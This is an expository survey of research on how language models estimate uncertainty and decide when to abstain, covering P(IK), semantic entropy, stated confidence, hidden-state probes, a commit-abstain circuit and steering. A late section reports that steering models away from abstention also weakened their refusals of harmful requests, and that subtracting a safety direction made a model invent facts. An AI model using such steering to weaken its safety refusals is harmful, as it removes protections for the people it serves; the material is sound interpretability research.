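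P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it writes anything, of whether it will answer a question correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the model learned to predict a two-thirds chance of success. P(IK) takes little compute to use once trained, but the training needs many questions with known answers.

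A predictor trained to recognise which questions a model can answer transfers imperfectly to new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well such a predictor separated questions that the model usually got right from the rest. After training on trivia alone, it scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.62 on school mathematics problems. Adding arithmetic, programming and word prediction to the training data raised the mathematics score to 0.75, although the data still included no problems from that test.

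The easiest method is to ask the assistant how confident it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0% to 10% to "Almost certain" for 90% to 100%. Asking works with any assistant and takes only a few extra tokens. However, the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

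### Comparisons on newer models

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Two agreement scores, Deg and EigV, performed best overall. Both measure degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into strict groups. Deg is based on the average similarity between pairs of answers. EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain, and the estimate can be fractional. How well each method performed depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

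Agreement and stated confidence compare differently as signals of error in reasoning models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. They also tested a combined score, the simple average of stated confidence and agreement. The table shows the average AUROC.

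| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two samples did better than using either score alone over eight. Two samples either match or don't, so agreement between them is a crude measure, and adding stated confidence helps separate questions that would otherwise tie. A reasoning model may also consider and reject several answers within one sample, so some of its uncertainty may not show up as disagreement between samples. The general pattern had exceptions, such as law questions with eight samples, where agreement had an AUROC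 of 0.668 and stated confidence only 0.594.

Müller and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about stated confidence when they measured calibration instead of ranking. They collected long answers to science and mathematics questions from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. Stated confidence had no relationship with accuracy in instruction-tuned models and was slightly better in reasoning models, most clearly in gpt-oss. The two sets of results are compatible, because a score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. None of these three comparisons included the leading commercial assistants of late 2026.

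*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to score each part of a long answer separately. The simplest splits the answer into claims and scores each claim by the average probability that resampled answers entail it. This matched or beat more complex scores, including ones that turn each claim into a question, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which can mix true and false claims. Removing low-scoring claims was also highly effective at making the answers more factual.

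### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement between sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

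| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. When every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so an error repeated in every sample scores at least as low as any right answer. The same can happen when a question has a false premise and every sampled answer is based on that premise.

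Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the total. If this continues in newer models, checking whether answers agree will catch a smaller share of their errors.

Models sometimes make confident errors about facts they can recall under other conditions. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations about such facts were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing methods for reducing hallucination had little effect on these confident errors.

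A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats in every sample. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its output with that of the original probe. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a measure of disagreement between models to the usual score for agreement among one model's samples. Either method is likely to miss a misconception that both models learned from similar training data.

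### Different answers that are all acceptable

A model's sampled answers can vary even when the model is right. Farquhar and colleagues describe a correct answer that semantic entropy flagged as an error because some samples gave the full date of BSkyB's digital launch and others gave only the year. Deg and EigV may handle such cases better because they can treat two answers as partly similar.

Grouping answers by meaning can't help detect errors when a question has several right answers. If a model answers five times that PGGB is the film guild and five times that it is the genome software, the semantic entropy is 0.69, although every answer is right. The assistant could respond to the high score by asking which one the person means.

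P(IK) can mislead in the opposite direction. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a number from 1 to 100 that isn't prime (and isn't 1). A model that picked at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its measured success would overstate what it knows.

### Reducing the cost of sampling

Sampling is especially compute-intensive with reasoning models, because each sample includes a full chain of reasoning. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so eight samples could take 480,000 tokens. Their combined score requires less compute because it gets most of its benefit from two samples.

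*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids resampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states. Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss errors that the model repeats every time.

### Stated confidence that is nearly always high

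*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, so their stated confidence can barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

Models also give inconsistent confidence figures. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Presenting the options as the user's answers reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it, with average totals between 135% and 243%.

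Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) gave ordinary models three examples of slow, step-by-step thinking. Their calibration improved on both sets of questions and by all three measures.
- *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified parts of the model that raise its stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. This requires access to the model's internals.
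- *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a confidence based on how often its samples agreed. The experiment failed as originally planned, and only a later modification rescued it.

### Faults in testing confidence scores

To calculate an AUROC, researchers have to label each answer as right or wrong. Many have done this automatically with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. It then combines the shares of the two texts that this sequence covers into a single score.

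Scoring answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, can mark a right answer as wrong because it is long. Suppose the reference answer is "Portugal" and the model writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal." The two share only the word "Portugal", which is one of the model's seven words and the entire reference, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.25. Under a common cutoff of 0.3, the answer counts as an error.

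*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how mistakes in labelling answers as right or wrong can make an error detector look better than it is. Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the confidence score add noise but don't favour any method. But if the score is the product of token probabilities, it falls as answers get longer. If longer correct answers are also more likely to be mislabelled as wrong, low scores will coincide with those false labels, and the detector will seem to be finding errors when it is partly measuring length.

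One study tested eight methods of detecting likely errors with seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect, and the ranking of the methods changed with the labels. People also judged 450 answers. Labels from a language model that compared each answer with the reference answer agreed best with the human judgments and were the least affected by answer length.

When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE-L labels with a language model's judgments, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral 7B on real search queries. This is a 31% fall, although the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. In another test with ROUGE-L labels, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition added no information.

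The two papers differ on how well answer length predicts errors once the correctness labels are better. Santilli and colleagues found that scores based only on length ranked last when a language model judged the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that wrong answers tended to be longer and that the best length-based score came close to semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.751 against 0.773 on Llama and 0.713 against 0.732 on Mistral. Length may therefore be a sign of error for some models and questions, and a new detector should at least outperform it.

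Using a language model as the judge can introduce other biases. If the same model produces the confidence score and judges the answers, it may make the same mistakes in both roles, which would make the score look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking the judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

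## What hidden states reveal, and why the model may answer anyway

Tan and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, to catch errors that the model repeats in every answer. Other researchers have trained probes to predict, before the model writes anything, whether a question has an answer. These probes often flag as unanswerable questions that the model then answers confidently. The hidden states therefore contain some information about answerability that does not appear in the reply.

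### How to train a probe

To train a probe for answerability, a researcher needs questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. The model processes each question, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, usually from a middle or later layer. At that point the model has processed the whole question but has not started its answer.

The most common probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability:

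P(answerable) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* is −0.5. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe gives the question an 88% chance of being answerable. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the weights and *b*, until answerable questions tend to get high probabilities and unanswerable ones low.

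Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred questions can fit its training labels perfectly by luck. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on questions left out of its training.

A simpler method averages the hidden states of the answerable questions and those of the unanswerable ones, then subtracts the first average from the second. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a new question's hidden state lies along it, the more the question resembles the unanswerable group. Researchers can also add this direction to the hidden states while the model is running, a technique called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

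Query-level uncertainty is measured from the question alone, before the model answers. One such measure, P(IK), needs training. Itai and colleagues describe another, Internal Confidence, from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026). It needs no training and uses hidden states to estimate whether a query lies within the model's knowledge.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

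A system can give a wrong answer to a reasonable question, or it can answer a question that has no answer. Most abstention methods try to prevent both mistakes with a threshold on one confidence score. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one score can prevent both.

The experiment used five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The questions came from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as philosophical questions. Most of the models received 150 questions of each kind. They answered 28% to 42% of the factual questions correctly.

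For each question, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token as measures of output confidence. To make the comparison fair, Wagner trained the same type of classifier on these measures as on the hidden states.

Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 on four models and 0.64 on the largest. It was much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, at 0.54 to 0.67, and the largest model again scored lowest. The hidden-state probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the same task. Hidden states also predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.6 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the others.

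The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Question and response | Output confidence | Answerability score from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The model's output confidence was about the same for unanswerable questions as for ordinary wrong answers. A confidence threshold that rejects the unanswerable questions therefore also rejects most answers of middling confidence, many of which are right. The probe has the opposite weakness, giving nearly the same score to right and wrong answers.

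The probe's training labels might have caused that weakness, since they put right and wrong answers in the same class. To check, Wagner trained a probe on only the unanswerable questions and the ones the model answered correctly. It still separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, so the hidden states themselves seem to group wrongly answered questions with correctly answered ones.

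### How much of the signal is wording

Much of the near-perfect result on SelfAware comes from the wording of the questions. Philosophical questions use different words from factual ones, and a classifier can learn the difference without access to a language model. Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a question and ignores their order, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87.

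A harder test used CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner took 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without. Both groups come from the same forum and period, so they differ much less in style. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models. On CREPE, AUROC measures how well each signal separates the two groups.

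| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), obtained by asking the model | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | – | 0.74–0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.65–0.70 |

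The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question was sound helped only a little, because they rated nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and questions with false premises 0.84. The hidden states distinguished the two better than any of the output signals, but an AUROC of about 0.7 is mediocre for a detector. The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware are a poor guide to how a probe would perform on real questions.

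The last row of the table is some evidence that probes detect more than wording. A probe trained on SelfAware, which has no Reddit questions, did nearly as well on CREPE as one trained on CREPE itself. Wagner also tested questions about countries that don't exist. The SelfAware probe for Gemma 2 2B separated them from questions about real countries with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Output confidence scored 0.90 on the invented countries because the model was less confident when the names were unfamiliar. Output confidence fails mainly when the model answers confidently anyway, as it does when a question contains a plausible false premise.

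Wagner also tested ordinary questions about obscure facts, which are closer to the case of Kalai's birthday. The questions covered the capitals, official languages and currencies of countries, including some, such as Nauru and Comoros, that small models have learned little about. In five combinations of model and subject, hidden states separated the obscure countries from the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output signals. Wagner sorted the countries by prominence before testing the models, so a detector could get such a score by recognising famous countries rather than facts the model has learned. However, the AUROC was still 0.96 on 30 groups of capital-city questions where a measure of prominence was no better than chance.

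### Prompting a model to challenge premises

If a model's hidden states contain a signal about false premises, telling the model to look for them might be enough to make it use that signal. Wagner tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. Many of the challenges were hallucinations, such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

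Wagner then used a probe to score how answerable each question was, and gave the special prompt to the 35% with the lowest scores and the ordinary prompt to the rest. Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When a random 35% got the special prompt instead, it challenged 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions.

Wagner says this roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but the published rates imply a smaller gain. With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%. If about one question in four had a false premise, as in CREPE, the share would rise from 30% to 50%.

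Challenging a false premise also helps only if the correction is right. Wagner compared Llama's explicit challenges with the benchmark's corrections, using a model that classifies whether one text supports another. The classifier confirmed 53% of the challenges. Some of the others were confident but wrong, and some were probably right but worded too differently for the classifier to match.

### Two thresholds

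Because output confidence and the probe detect different mistakes, Wagner combined them in a policy with two thresholds. The system answers only if the question's answerability score and the answer's confidence are both high enough. Wagner limited the system to answering at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones that the model gets wrong. Wagner certified each limit using an exact binomial bound on held-out questions, with a total failure chance of 10%.

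On Llama 3.1 8B, this policy met both limits and kept 75% of the model's correct answers. A threshold on confidence alone also met them but kept only 31%, because it had to be very strict to reject the unanswerable questions. On Qwen2.5 14B, the two-threshold policy met both limits and kept 47%, while the confidence threshold did not meet both.

These percentages rest on very few questions. The test set for Llama contained 16 right answers, of which the two-threshold policy kept 12 and the confidence threshold kept five. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, the policy passed certification 68 times, and its average coverage of right answers was 59%. The policy failed certification on the three other models.

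On Llama, a single score that a classifier learned from both signals also met both limits and did slightly better, keeping 81% of the right answers. Wagner still prefers two thresholds because they show which score controls which risk, information that is useful for diagnosing a system.

The limit of 50% is also loose. Llama got 63 of the 150 answerable questions right (42%) and 87 wrong. A system that kept 75% of the right answers would give 47, and the limits would also allow up to 43 wrong answers and 22 answers to unanswerable questions. The actual error rates in the certification data were much lower. The policy accepted three of 18 wrong answers and none of 41 unanswerable questions. Stricter limits on wrong answers failed on every model, partly because there were only about 20 wrong answers per model to test them on.

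Certification left more sound questions unanswered on CREPE, where the probe's signal is weaker. With a limit of 15% on answers to questions with false premises, four of the five models qualified for a certificate, but they could answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

### Recognising a name

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain a signal, but not that the model uses the signal when it answers. The probe might pick up a side effect of the wording that has no influence on the reply. Researchers find out what does influence the reply by changing the hidden states and observing what the model does.

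Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models respond to names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features of the hidden states that were active on one group and not the other, and scored each feature by the difference between the two groups in how often it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

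The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on unfamiliar names, including altered versions such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features also worked as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every time, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer use this feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player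 it had previously declined to discuss.

These results are good evidence that name recognition affects whether the model declines, though the artificial changes were large, about twice the normal size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from the pretrained version of Gemma, which developers had not yet taught to decline questions, yet they controlled whether the chat version declined. Ferrando and colleagues infer that instruction tuning made use of an existing mechanism for recognising names. They also found that the unknown-name feature reduces the attention of the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name.

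Anthropic researchers describe a related mechanism in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to Itai and colleagues' summary, the model declines by default, and features for known names suppress that response so that it can answer. If those features activate by mistake, the model hallucinates. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* gives the example of Michael Batkin, an invented person. Claude declined to answer a question about him but began to hallucinate when the researchers added signals of familiarity.

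This mechanism could explain errors such as the invented birthdays for Kalai. A model may have seen his name on many papers without learning his birthday. If the familiar name switches off the default response, the model has to produce a date without knowing the real one. But the mechanism concerns names, so it doesn't explain why models answer questions that lack necessary details or that nobody can answer.

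### The margin between answering and declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a more general explanation. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The unanswerable ones were questions that nobody can answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

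Nguyen and colleagues measured the model's preference just before it writes its first token. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin compares the highest logits in the two groups:

Δ(*x*) = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

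If the best answer token has a logit of 15 and the best abstention token has 12.8, the margin is 2.2, so the answer token is about nine times as likely as the abstention token (exp(2.2) ≈ 9). A margin of zero or more counts as a preference for answering. This measure matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models averaging from 11% to 41%. It also favoured declining on 29% of the answerable questions.

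### Which parts of the model move the margin

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Each of these parts adds its output to the hidden state. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore write the margin as a sum, if they held one normalisation step fixed:

Δ(*x*) = κ(*x*) + Σₖ *v*ₖ(*x*)

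Here *v*ₖ is the direct contribution of part *k*, and κ collects the remaining terms. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours declining.

Nguyen and colleagues followed this sum through the layers for unanswerable questions. The contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, whether the model eventually answered or declined. The sum then fell sharply below zero when the model declined. When it answered, the sum kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model early on builds up a commitment to answer, and that a later correction is often too weak to overturn it.

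The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Each part's contribution includes only its direct effect on the final logits. An early part may matter mainly through its effect on later parts, which its direct contribution would not include. An early preference for answer tokens may also mean little, because nearly all tokens count as answer tokens.

To find the parts that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues used a method called causal gating:

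1. They attach a dial to each candidate part. At 1 the part works normally, and at 0 it is off.
2. They adjust all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From there, they continue the adjustment twice, once while pushing every dial towards 1 and once while pushing every dial towards 0.
4. A part that stays on despite the push towards 0 counts as "commitment-promoting". A part that stays off despite the push towards 1 counts as "abstention-promoting".

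Parts whose dials simply follow the push are irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues call the remaining parts the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained 2% to 12% of the heads and MLPs, depending on the model. The parts that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention.

However, the names of the two groups are misleading. The method keeps a part on if its contribution is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whatever its sign. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a part that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because switching it off would help. By the same rule, a part that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it only encourages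 the model to decline.

This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting parts, the model switched from declining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions and from answering to declining on only 3.4%. If those parts had mainly promoted answering, removing them should have made the model decline more often.

Amplifying the parts gave results that fit their names better. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting parts by up to three raised the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 30% to 42%. Doing the same to the abstention-promoting parts lowered it from 30% to 20%, but the models also declined more answerable questions. The experiments show that a small share of the model strongly affects whether it declines, but the evidence is mixed on whether an early group promotes answering and a late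 group corrects it.

### A small policy that uses the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's parts to each question's margin. It made the right decision on 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than following the sign of the margin. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen parts outside the circuit did no better than the margin. A logistic regression on the circuit's contributions gained 10.6 points, so most of the benefit comes from the choice of parts rather than the network's complexity.

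Most of the improvement came from the models wrongly declining fewer questions. The share of answerable questions they declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, which made them considerably more useful. The share of unanswerable questions they answered fell much less, from 29.6% to about 24.5% (calculated from the published accuracy), so the policy prevented only about one in six of the unsupported answers.

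The gain also varied by question type. Accuracy rose from 71% to 92% on questions that nobody can answer, but only from 67% to 75% when the answer was missing from a passage. Questions that nobody can answer may be easier to recognise from their wording, as Wagner found with SelfAware. On two further datasets not used in training, the average gain over the margin was 6.9 points. The method also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

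The two detailed examples in the paper show how hard such answers are to label. In one, Llama 3.2 3B answered yes when asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A single MLP added 8.27 to the margin, which ended at 7.94. The benchmark treats the question as an unsolved research problem, but many people would find the model's answer reasonable.

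In the other example, a passage about a Scottish election states that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. The question asks, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The study counts this as an unsupported answer, but the reply comes close to correcting the false premise, and Kirichenko and colleagues would count such a correction as abstention.

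### Steering a model towards abstention

If declining depends on a direction in the hidden states, developers might reduce hallucination by pushing the model along it. They would also need to know whether the same direction controls safety refusals. Two studies from November 2026 tested both ideas. To steer a model, they add a direction **r** of length 1, multiplied by a strength *m*, to the hidden state:

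*h*′ = *h* + *m***r**

A positive *m* should make the model abstain more and a negative *m* less.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction behind several kinds of unanswerable question. They calculated separate directions for passages without the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises, then compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, so the directions partly overlapped. They then found the one direction that best matched the three separate ones.

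Steering along this shared direction raised the abstention rate on questions the models had previously answered to between 78% and 100%, depending on the model and dataset. The rate also rose to about 90% on trivia questions, which were not used to find the direction. Steering along random directions at the same strength produced an abstention rate of at most 13%. Steering the opposite way along the shared direction made the models answer most of the unanswerable questions they had previously declined.

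However, a high abstention rate is not necessarily an improvement. One trivia question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the steered Qwen model replied that the question had a false premise and there was no such person. The study counted this hallucination as an abstention because its judge did not check whether responses were correct. In Qwen, only 28% of steered responses withheld an answer completely, while 60% combined an abstention with an answer, nearly always by rejecting the premise.

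Steering models along the direction also made them decline small talk. On 50 conversational openers, abstention rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally gave a friendly answer to "Hey man, what's up?", but when steered it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction may therefore represent a general tendency to withhold a response rather than a lack of knowledge specifically.

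Itai and colleagues used matched pairs of prompts to try to isolate the reason for abstaining more carefully. Directions calculated from 64 pairs changed Qwen3-4B's behaviour more than directions calculated from unrelated datasets, which also differ in subject and style. In one test, the model confidently dated an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance to 1940. When the researchers added the ambiguity direction, it asked which bill the user meant.

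### Do abstention and safety refusal share a direction?

Both studies found that directions for abstention partly overlap with the direction for safety refusal. Lim and colleagues measured cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.68 between their shared abstention direction and a safety refusal direction. Itai and colleagues measured 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety refusal, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety refusal. These last two values are small but larger than expected by chance, since random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

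The values in the study by Lim and colleagues may be higher partly because they took harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so their safety direction may also reflect differences in topic. The models and the types of unanswerable question also differed, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Models gave different reasons for declining depending on which direction Lim and colleagues steered them along. With the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of valid responses cited a lack of information, uncertainty or a false premise. With the safety direction, at least 96% cited safety or used the language of a safety refusal.

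Changing one behaviour can still change the other. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model at first expressed uncertainty, but when they subtracted the safety direction, it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. Lim and colleagues found that steering models away from abstention also made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention for missing knowledge but not safety refusals, whereas changing either the safety or the missing-knowledge direction affected all three behaviours.

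A developer who adjusts hidden states to reduce over-abstention should therefore retest safety refusals, even if all the examples used to find the direction were harmless.

### Who can use these methods

All these methods require access to the model's internals. A company that uses a commercial assistant over the internet typically receives only the text of each reply, and sometimes token probabilities, so it can't train a probe or steer the model. The assistant's developer can do both, and so can anyone who runs an open model. The computation is modest enough that Wagner ran all of the experiments on a laptop with 24 GB of memory.

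Most of the work in building a probe is collecting labelled questions that resemble the ones people will ask. A probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question loses much of its accuracy on another, and a new model needs a new probe because its hidden states are different.

Apart from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experiments used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. Larger models may be better at judging their own knowledge, which would narrow the gap between what their hidden states reveal and how they reply. Wagner does not claim that the gap persists in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Lim and colleagues point out that reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and that it is unclear where in that chain a developer should steer them.

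## Assistants limited to one subject or document collection

Most companies that use a commercial model can't read its hidden states, but they choose which subject their assistant covers and which documents it searches. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches the documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

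Chithari, Young and colleagues (2026), in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, describe an assistant of this kind for the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It answers questions from scientists who are submitting structures:

1. Before anyone asks anything, the system splits the archive's documentation into 183 overlapping passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
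2. When a message arrives, a language model judges whether it is on topic. The assistant declines sales pitches, job applications and other unrelated messages without searching.
3. For other messages, the system finds the 30 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It keeps eight of them, favouring relevant passages that don't repeat one another.
4. GPT-4.1-mini writes an answer from the eight passages and cites the documents they came from. Its instructions tell it to admit when the passages are insufficient.

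The search can return eight passages even if none contains the answer. If someone asks a railway's assistant whether they can take a kayak on the train, the search may find the rules for bicycles and surfboards, and the model may use them to answer confidently about kayaks.

Such an assistant has to check whether a query is on its subject (step 2) and whether the passages contain the answer (step 4). The kayak question is on topic for the railway, but the documents may not answer it. Chithari and colleagues built both checks into the help desk but published no error rate for either.

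### A gate built from the documents

Using a language model to check the subject adds a model call to every message. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a cheaper gate that uses the embeddings of the documents:

1. An embedding model turns every document into a list of 768 numbers.
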